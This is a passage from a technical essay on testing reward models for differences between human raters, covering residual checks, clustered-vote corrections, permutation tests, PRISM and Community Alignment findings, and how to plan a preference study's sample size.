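| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

A comparison here is one set of responses, which may contain more than two.

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, which makes a reward model's errors on their votes harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. A reward model that predicts votes poorly on this topic would be wrong more often about women than men, even if their preferences were identical. Community Alignment avoids this problem by giving raters shared prompts.

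### Errors that cancel out

The check uses votes that the reward model was not trained on. For each vote, the residual is y − p, where y is 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's predicted probability that the rater would choose the first response. The analyst averages the residuals by rater, group, data source or response feature.

A preference for longer responses averages out if the order of the responses is random, as with the variance estimates for MultiPref. The analyst should therefore arrange each pair so that y = 1 means choosing the response with more of the feature being tested, such as the longer or funnier one. Putting the response the model scores higher first gives a different check, because the average residual then equals the model's accuracy minus its average confidence.

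In the running example, one type of rater prefers the longer response with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A reward model that predicts 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated overall, and it meets the standard in *Judging with Confidence* that a judge should report the share of the population that prefers a response. But its average residual is +0.3 for the first type and −0.3 for the second, so it is wrong by 0.3 about every rater.

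*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a stronger condition called multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many groups. The groups can overlap. Applied to raters, the condition for group g is

P(y = 1 | prediction is v, rater in g) = v, for every prediction v

A reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the responses can't meet this condition for two groups that disagree about the same pair, however much data it has. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures the failure by squaring the gap between the observed share and each prediction, then averaging over the group. The result is 0.09 for each rater type, which is the variance between types, and 0 for all raters together.

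With real data, the analyst sorts votes into bins with similar predictions, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and compares the number of wins in each bin with the number predicted:

X² = sum over groups and bins of (wins − sum of p)² / (sum of p(1 − p))

If the votes are independent and the predictions correct, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each combination of group and bin. Suppose there are two groups of 100 raters, and each rater votes once. The model predicts 50 votes for the longer response in each group, but the actual counts are about 80 and 20. Each group adds 30²/25 = 36, so X² is about 72, far above the 5% cut-off of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom.

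In practice, the data don't record each rater's type. If 60% of women and 40% of men are long-preferring, women choose the longer response 56% of the time and men 44%. The average residuals by gender are only ±0.06, although the model's error for every rater is 0.3. If the types are equally common among women and men, the average residuals by gender are zero. Good calibration in every demographic group is therefore weak evidence that raters agree.

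Using several reward models doesn't remove the need for this check. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) finds that a small ensemble can match the observed vote shares better than any single deterministic model. In the running example, a model that scores longer responses higher and one that scores shorter responses higher would together match the even split perfectly. But raters who all chose at random would also produce an even split, so a good match doesn't show that the models correspond to real groups.

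### Clustered votes and many groups

The chi-square check gives far too many false alarms when raters vote more than once. Suppose two countries have the same mix of the two types, and each rater casts 67 votes, the median in Community Alignment. Two votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.36, so the variance of a country's average is 1 + 66 × 0.36, or about 25, times as large as it would be with independent votes. A test at the 5% level that ignores this correlation would report a difference between the countries 69% of the time. Real correlations are probably much smaller, but even a correlation of 0.02 would raise the false-alarm rate to 20%.

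To fix this, the analyst adds up each rater's residuals and estimates the standard error from how much these totals vary between raters. The analyst can also estimate it with a bootstrap that resamples whole raters.

Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 50 independent groups and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version uses that stricter threshold for the smallest p-value, then loosens it slightly for each larger one.

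Testing every rater separately is rarely worthwhile. After a Bonferroni correction for 1,500 raters, a PRISM rater with 19 votes on evenly matched pairs would have to choose the longer response all 19 times for the result to be significant. A rater who chooses the longer response with probability 0.8 would do so all 19 times in only 1.4% of cases. A single test of how much the number of votes for the longer response varies across all raters has much more power.

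### Shuffling votes within an item

When items have several raters, the analyst can use a permutation test, which doesn't require the reward model to be right. The analyst totals each rater's residuals, squares each total and adds up the squares. They then shuffle the rater codes among the votes on each item and recalculate the sum, doing this 999 times in all. To get the p-value, they count the shuffles with a sum at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000.

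In the running example with ten votes per rater, the average squared total is 10.6, compared with about 2.5 after shuffling if many raters judge each item. A bad prediction for an item appears in both the real data and every shuffle, so it adds noise but can't cause a false alarm. For sets of four responses, the analyst can subtract the average length of all four, weighted by their predicted probabilities, from the length of the chosen response.

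To compare groups, the analyst should instead keep each rater's votes together and shuffle the group labels among raters. Shuffling individual votes between women and men would produce a significant result whenever raters differed enough, even if the differences had nothing to do with gender.

The within-item test works on Community Alignment's shared prompts but not on PRISM. It would also help to interpret the survey that Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran before collecting Community Alignment. They showed each of 15,000 people 20 prompts, with responses written to express opposing values, and scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1. People's average scores varied widely, but each average covers only about seven prompts. If everyone chose at random among the three scored responses, 95% of the averages would still fall roughly between 0.2 and 0.8.

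### Preferences that reverse between datasets

To use residuals, an analyst has to decide which features to check. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find features automatically and applied it to seven datasets. For each pair of responses, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each difference from a few of 32 learned features, four on average.

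A language model read five pairs with high values of a feature and described how the responses differed, such as "uses emojis". A second language model applied each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only features whose values correlated significantly with its answers. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, controlling for length. On average, the features predicted votes with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model.

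Each dataset had its own autoencoder, so Movva and colleagues used a language model to label a shared set of features in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes helped a response win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt its chances in HH-RLHF. Reddit users also favoured informal language, but in PRISM an informal tone hurt a response's chances and had the largest effect of any shared feature.

This shows that the datasets reward different things, but not that Reddit users and PRISM participants have different tastes. The Reddit data compare pairs of comments that people wrote, and a comment counts as preferred if it has at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other. PRISM participants rated chatbots' answers, often on subjects such as abortion. The same person might enjoy a joke in a Reddit thread and dislike one from a chatbot in a serious conversation. Both groups would have to judge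 the same items to show whether the difference comes from the raters or from what they were rating.

Refusals show what happens when a developer pools such datasets. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, so refusals won about 35% of the time. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points, so refusals won about 57% of the time. If a reward model trained on equal numbers of these pairs couldn't tell the sources apart, it would give a refusal a 46% chance of winning. Its average residual for refusals would be −11 points on Arena and +11 on HH-RLHF.

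The source label would reveal the conflict but not its cause. Arena users were judging answers to their own requests, while Anthropic had told some of its raters to identify the more harmful reply. The practical problem for a developer is the same whatever the cause. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 Arena votes where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%.

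### Raters who prefer prose to lists

Differences between raters within one dataset are better evidence of varied tastes than differences between datasets, because the instructions and the source of the responses are the same. For Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues modeled each rater's weight on each feature as a random effect. The weights varied most for prose over bulleted lists, with a mean of −0.37 in log-odds and a standard deviation of 0.42. The next-largest standard deviation was 0.22. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer prose, although it is one of the least popular features overall.

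They also tested whether personal weights predict new votes. They fitted shared weights to raters with few votes, then used up to 16 conversations from each of the other raters to estimate a personal weight on prose. On those raters' remaining conversations, the AUROC improved by up to 1.1%, and the gain was statistically significant in a bootstrap that resampled raters. A random error in one conversation wouldn't help predict votes in another, so at least part of the difference between raters persists across conversations. But some raters may write more prompts that call for a list, such as requests for travel plans. Repeating the analysis on the shared prompts alone would address this.

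The results for demographic groups are less secure, because Movva and colleagues used ordinary logistic regressions that treat all of a rater's votes as independent. The difference by gender in the weight on prose had a p-value of 0.000005. If raters cast about 65 votes each and their weights have a standard deviation of 0.42, the variance of a group's estimated weight is roughly 3.6 times what these regressions assume. Correcting the variance raises the p-value to around 0.02, which isn't significant after correction for about 30 features. The strongest result, a difference between political groups in how much they like cultural or spiritual reflections, would still be clearly significant after the same adjustment.

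### Small gains from personal data on PRISM

On PRISM, a large part of the difference between raters is in how they use the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained one reward model on the pooled data and then fitted a personal line for each of 1,394 raters:

rating = slope × reward + offset

Estimates from a few ratings are noisy, so the method moves each rater's slope and offset towards the average, and further for raters with less data. Using these slopes and offsets reduced the typical error on held-out ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Personal offsets alone reduced it by 7.5%.

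An offset only reflects how high or low someone's ratings are in general, and it cancels out when the same rater compares two responses. A positive slope can't change which response the model ranks first either. The model therefore ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly both with and without the personal lines. Only one rater had a negative slope, which would mean that they tended to prefer the responses the model scored lower. Moving the slopes towards the average may have hidden other negative slopes, but there is little sign here of a large group with opposite preferences overall.

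Some of the offset may also come from the conversation rather than the rater. When Raj held out whole conversations for testing, the improvement fell to 5.9%. Individual ratings can be unstable too. In 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM, the prompt, answer and chatbot were all the same.

Demographics explained almost none of the differences. Raj compared the slopes and offsets across age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After a Bonferroni correction, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

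*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked at specific features of PRISM responses, comparing only answers to the same prompt. Longer answers generally got higher ratings, but raters differed in how much weight they gave to length. The model let this weight vary between conversations as well as between raters, and stable differences between raters remained.

These differences did little to improve prediction. Adding personal information to the pooled model raised accuracy on held-out pairs by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model raised it by 1.11. With a median of six conversations per rater, the personal weights were too noisy to help much. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also cite PRISM-X, a follow-up that re-recruited 530 of the participants two years later and found only marginal gains from training on a person's own data. An analyst who finds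 patterns in the residuals should therefore try a better pooled model before attributing them to differences between raters.

Raters' comments on earlier conversations were more informative than their general priorities. Raters who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Before the conversations, raters had scored the importance of seven qualities, such as creativity and factual accuracy. These scores didn't reliably predict the weights on text features chosen to measure the same qualities. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu reassigned the survey answers to random raters 1,000 times, the real answers didn't match the weights significantly better than the reassigned ones (p = 0.17).

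Average rewards are a poor substitute for residuals when comparisons are made between groups. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences in average reward between most pairs of demographic groups in every reward model tested. But as with r² on HH-RLHF, scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so groups with different prompts can have different average rewards even if the model predicts their votes equally well.

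Accuracy by rater is more relevant but can also mislead. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models predicting individual people's opinions of texts were more accurate for people who agreed with others, and that having more labels from a person was not significantly associated with better accuracy. A person who often disagrees with others may have unusual tastes or be answering carelessly. Residuals for a particular feature can help to tell these apart. Someone who consistently favours short answers will have negative residuals for length even on pairs where most people chose the shorter answer, whereas a careless rater would choose the longer answer too often on those pairs.

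## How much data a test needs: planning a preference study

The median rater in PRISM held six conversations, too few to estimate that rater's taste for long answers. A developer who commissions a new study can choose how many raters to recruit and how many votes to ask of each. Suppose the developer wants to know whether raters differ in their taste for long answers.

The developer first has to decide the smallest difference that would matter. A convenient measure is ρ, the correlation between two votes by the same rater when each vote compares a longer answer with a shorter one. In the running example of two rater types, ρ is 0.36. Real differences are probably smaller. If votes split evenly overall and ρ is 0.05, raters' probabilities of choosing the longer answer have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so most raters choose it between 39% and 61% of the time.

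### From a correlation to a number of raters

If we code each vote as +1 for the longer answer and −1 for the shorter one, the product of two votes by the same rater is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. With evenly split votes, the average of this product is ρ, which is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 in the running example.

A rater with T votes supplies T(T − 1)/2 such products, and n raters supply

N = n × T(T − 1)/2

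If all raters are alike, each product has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two products are uncorrelated even when they share a vote, because the shared vote cancels out when they are multiplied together. The average of all N products therefore has a standard error of 1/√N. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, ρ has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in all. Setting ρ = 2.8/√N and solving for n gives

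n ≈ (2.8/ρ)² / (T(T − 1)/2)

With ρ = 0.05, the developer needs 3,136 raters with two votes each, but only about 70 with ten votes each. With ρ = 0.36, the developer needs about 61 raters with two votes each. Halving ρ quadruples the number of raters needed. A developer who is interested only in positive correlations can use a one-sided test, which replaces 2.8 with 2.5 and needs about a fifth fewer raters. The earlier calculation for the running example gave 50 raters because it used a one-sided test.

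### Where the formula fails

With two votes per rater, the formula is accurate even when ρ is large. An exact test on 61 raters rejects if at least 39 or at most 22 of them give two matching votes. This test has 79% power in the running example.

With more votes per rater, the formula underestimates how much data a test needs. It treats a rater's products as independent, which is true only if raters are alike. If a rater strongly prefers longer responses, nearly all of their 45 products are positive, so the average varies more from sample to sample than the formula assumes. The table compares the formula with a more accurate calculation for ρ = 0.05, assuming raters' tastes follow a bell curve.

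| Votes per rater | Raters, by the formula | Raters, closer calculation | Total votes, closer calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,136 | 3,140 | 6,280 |
| 5 | 314 | 350 | 1,750 |
| 10 | 70 | 90 | 900 |
| 20 | 17 | 30 | 600 |

For ρ = 0.36 and ten votes, the formula gives 1.3 raters, which can't be right. Whenever it gives fewer than about 100, the developer should simulate the study a thousand times rather than rely on the formula, generating votes with the expected ρ and counting how often the planned test rejects.

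The formula also assumes that every item involves the attribute. If only half of a rater's items differ noticeably in length and the analyst uses all the votes, only about a quarter of the products come from two informative items. The average correlation then falls to a quarter of ρ, and the study needs 16 times as many raters. If the analyst drops the uninformative items instead, a rater with ten votes has five useful ones, which supply 10 products instead of 45, so the study needs only 4.5 times as many raters.

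The formula above also assumes that the null hypothesis is a correlation of zero. A study may instead need to test whether the correlation is higher than some other value, for example because differences in care already link a rater's votes. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives a medical example with two measurements of each patient's spleen volume. Showing that the correlation is above 0.60 when it is really 0.70, with 80% power, requires a sample size of 260. For a gap of 0.10, the formula would give 784, which is too high because a sample estimates a strong correlation more precisely than a weak one. Votes carry less information than measurements, so they would require a sample size of about 470.

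Detecting a correlation takes far less data than measuring it precisely. With 61 raters and two votes each, the 95% interval for a ρ of 0.36 runs from about 0.13 to 0.59. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side takes about 1,300 raters. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, found three approaches to planning studies of this kind, all based on a confidence interval for the correlation. A developer who wants to know how much personalisation could achieve should recruit enough raters for a narrow interval, because a significant result alone is consistent with almost any amount of benefit.

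### Dividing a fixed budget

The total number of votes needed is 2 × (2.8/ρ)² / (T − 1), so a developer who only wants to detect a difference should ask each rater for more votes. But a study with few raters provides little evidence about everyone else. The table compares three ways to divide 1,000 votes among raters when ρ is 0.05.

| Design | Power to detect the difference | Standard error of the average | Chance of missing a 5% minority altogether |
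|---|---|---|---|
| 500 raters, 2 votes each | 20% | 1.6 points | below 0.1% |
| 100 raters, 10 votes each | about 83% | 1.9 points | 0.6% |
| 20 raters, 50 votes each | over 95% | 2.9 points | 36% |

The average here is the share of votes for the longer answer. A panel of twenty raters would almost certainly show that tastes vary, but more than a third of panels that size would include nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. The middle design is a reasonable compromise. No allocation helps if the developer recruits all the raters from one country but wants to serve another.

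### Decisions about single items

These numbers are low because the test pools votes over many items. A developer might instead want to decide for each item whether to average the disagreement away, personalise the answer or ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues work out how many votes would guarantee the right decision. They measure stable disagreement as the variance across raters of each rater's average vote, coded as above. This variance equals ρ when votes split evenly. They also measure the share of raters with no preference. In their simulation, the threshold for both quantities is 0.15, and the closest true value is 0.13 away.

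For one item with that margin, 95% confidence requires about 9,100 pairs of repeated votes, 36,000 single votes and 570 votes with the option to abstain. These are worst-case guarantees, and the simulation used at most 64 repeated pairs, 512 single votes and 64 votes with an abstain option per item. Saravanan and colleagues report that this combination reliably picked the right action, whereas single votes alone did no better than chance. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that with 64 repeated pairs, an evenly split item with almost no stable disagreement would look like a case for personalisation about 15% of the time. Developers are unlikely to buy that many for each of MultiPref's 10,000 items, so in practice they have to group items by some feature, such as length, and decide for each group.

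### Votes needed to test the Bradley–Terry model

A test of whether a single set of scores fits the win rates has a different data requirement, which depends on the number of options n and the number of votes k on each pair. Makur and Singh define the size of a misfit as the distance between the true win rates and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model, roughly the root-mean-square error over all pairs. The minimax rate is the misfit size below which every possible test fails in the worst case, meaning that its false-alarm and miss rates add up to more than one half. When raters compare every pair, this is the 1/√(nk) rate mentioned earlier.

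Their test needs at least two votes on a pair, for much the same reason that a test for differences between raters needs two votes from each rater. The square of an observed win rate contains chance variation as well as misfit, but the product of two separate votes equals, on average, the square of the true win rate.

A rate leaves out the constant, so you can't calculate a sample size from it alone. Singh and Davidov give an approximate power formula for comparisons with numerical margins, which can be used instead. If we treat votes on closely matched options as margins with a standard deviation of 0.5, 30 options with 10 votes on each pair (4,350 votes) give 80% power to detect a typical misfit of 6.4 percentage points per pair. Using 10 options with 100 votes on each pair (4,500 votes) lowers the detectable misfit to 3.4 points. More options help when the number of votes per pair is fixed,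 but when the total is fixed, it is better to compare fewer options more often, provided that they include the ones raters disagree about. Both figures assume independent votes.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the result to Thurstone's model and other models that turn a difference in scores into a probability. The rate is the same when raters compare every pair. If the comparisons form a single large loop, the best guarantee and the theoretical limit differ by a factor of √n, so nobody yet knows exactly how much data such a design needs. Comparisons that form a tree can't reveal misfit, as explained earlier, and no design can test pairs that nobody compared.

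More data and larger networks don't remove a misfit either. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the error of models based on score differences into two parts. A large enough network can make the first as small as desired. The second, called triangle-curl, is zero under the Bradley–Terry model, like the cyclic part described earlier. When it isn't zero, it sets a floor on the error, under some further assumptions. The paper leaves estimating triangle-curl from real votes to future work.

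### Correlations that pairs cannot reveal

Some questions cannot be answered from pairwise votes, however many the developer buys. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, studied the correlated probit model. It resembles the random-effects model for the Vienna students, but it has correlated normal utilities in place of personal scores and no separate error for each pair. The researchers proved that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce exactly the same win rate for every pair.

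For example, when all the options have the same mean, each option beats every other in exactly half of the votes, whatever the correlations are. The problem remains when the means differ. With K ≥ 3 options, the model has K − 2 more free parameters than there are win rates, so the win rates can't determine all the parameters.

Three-way choices contain information that pairwise win rates lack. For example, raters might choose among three answers, two long and one short, whose utilities have equal means and variances. If the three utilities are independent, each answer is the favourite of a third of raters. If the utilities of the two long answers have a correlation of 0.8, raters who like one tend to like the other, so the long answers split those raters' votes and the short one is the favourite of 43%. About 200 raters making one choice each would be enough to detect this, even though every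 pairwise win rate is still 50%.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that three-way data determine all the means and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. The proof uses the probability of each complete ranking of three options, which an analyst can calculate from how often each option is the favourite of the three and how often it wins each pairwise comparison. With only three options, the favourites alone give two independent frequencies, which are too few to determine the four unknowns. The developer should therefore also ask raters for their second choice or collect some pairwise comparisons.

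They also give an algorithm whose required number of observations grows with the square of the number of options, and they prove that no method can do much better. Scaling up a pilot study to twice as many options therefore takes about four times as much data. The guarantee isn't useful for choosing a sample size, though, because it includes the factor γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. If γ is 0.1, that factor is 10²⁴.

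In simulations, models predicted a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. When all the means were equal and the options were strongly correlated, a probit model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, and one trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time. The gains on real data were small. On sushi rankings, the three-way model reached 68%, against 65% for the pairwise model and 66% for a model with a single set of scores. On Netflix film ratings, the three-way model did no better than the model with a single set of scores. Most of the predictable part of people's choices comes from some films and kinds of sushi being more popular than others.

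### One three-way choice per person

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reached a similar conclusion for direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preference data without a separate reward model. They assume that a response's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features, and that the weights differ between raters. If two equal halves of the population have opposite weights, their preferences cancel out in every pair, as opposite tastes in length did earlier. One binary vote per person therefore can't identify the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many people.

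One choice per rater among three responses can reveal hidden differences between raters if the weights they give to features are independent of which responses they see, extreme weights are rare enough, and the features vary freely over some range that includes zero. These conditions come from a theorem that Fox and others published in 2012.

In the running example, suppose that raters choose between a short, a long and a very long answer, and that each step up in length multiplies the odds by 4 for long-preferring raters and divides them by 4 for short-preferring raters. All the pairwise win rates are 50%, but in a three-way choice the middle answer gets 19% of the votes instead of the 33% expected if everyone picked at random. Detecting this with 80% power would take about 77 raters making one three-way choice each, slightly more than the 61 needed with two linked votes. The pairwise votes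 are still useful, because without them the middle answer's low share could just mean that it is a worse answer.

This also helps explain why the California vehicle survey could detect varied tastes from one choice per person. Each respondent chose among six vehicles, not two.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one simulated choice per person. They sorted people into types with expectation–maximisation and trained a language model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best of these models predicted 52% and 55% of preferences correctly after training on binary votes, and 58% for both after training on three-way choices. Training with the true personality labels gave 76% and 77%, so three-way choices helped but left most of the gap. For the third personality, binary votes did slightly better than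 three-way choices, at 65% compared with 63%.

Rater codes are still needed despite both results. If raters' taste for length changed at random from one question to the next, the middle answer would also get 19% of the votes. Anonymous three-way choices can show that utilities are correlated when a rater chooses, but not that the same rater would have the same taste tomorrow. The impossibility results apply only to pairwise votes that can't be linked by rater. If one rater compares the short answer with each of the two long ones, and the rater's utilities don't change in between, the two votes show whether the short answer is that rater's favourite, just as a three-way choice does.

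### A complete design

Suppose the developer has a budget of 8,000 judgements, enough for 200 raters with 40 judgements each. A panel of that size will almost certainly include someone from a 5% minority. If three of each rater's judgements are repeats, the other 37 are enough to detect a standard deviation of about five percentage points in raters' preference for length, as long as the responses in every item differ in length.

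If five raters judge each item, the study covers 1,480 items. For 240 of the prompts, the developer can generate a short, a medium and a long answer and collect votes on all three pairs. This uses 720 items and gives 1,200 votes on each pair of lengths. That many votes would give about 90% power to detect the misfit in the first section's example, where the scores predict a win rate of 65% and the actual rate is 57%.

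| Design choice | What it makes possible | Cost in this study |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting random code for each rater | Testing whether a rater's votes lean the same way across items | Almost none |
| Five raters per item | Separating differences between raters from differences between items | 1,480 items instead of 7,400 |
| Three repeated questions per rater | Separating lasting reactions to an item from momentary ones | 600 judgements |
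| Closed loops of comparisons | Testing whether one set of scores fits | Three pairs instead of one for 240 prompts |
| Ranking three answers at once | Finding opposite tastes without rater codes | A third answer to read |
| Recorded instructions and dates | Checking whether a change in the task explains the differences | Almost none |

The rater code is the most worthwhile item in the table. With it, an analyst can group 7,400 separate votes into 133,200 pairs of votes by the same person. Shirali and colleagues also found a use for it in training. When each vote comes with a second vote by the same person, a developer can adjust direct preference optimisation to come closer to maximising the average reward across rater types.

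Three-way choices add less when the data includes rater codes. They are most valuable where codes are impossible, such as on a public website that promises not to track visitors. Developers who have already collected such choices should keep them in their original form. Community Alignment's raters picked the best of four responses, and splitting each choice into three anonymous pairs would discard the information that made it more useful than a binary vote.

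Dates are most informative if the developer plans for them. Each rater could do 20 judgements in one sitting and 20 a week later. This schedule also leaves room for the gap that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend before each repeat. The analyst can then compare the correlation between votes from the same sitting with that between votes a week apart. If the two are about equal, a passing mood can't explain why a rater's votes lean the same way. If the instructions have to change during the study, every rater should work under both versions so the analyst can compare each person's votes before and after.
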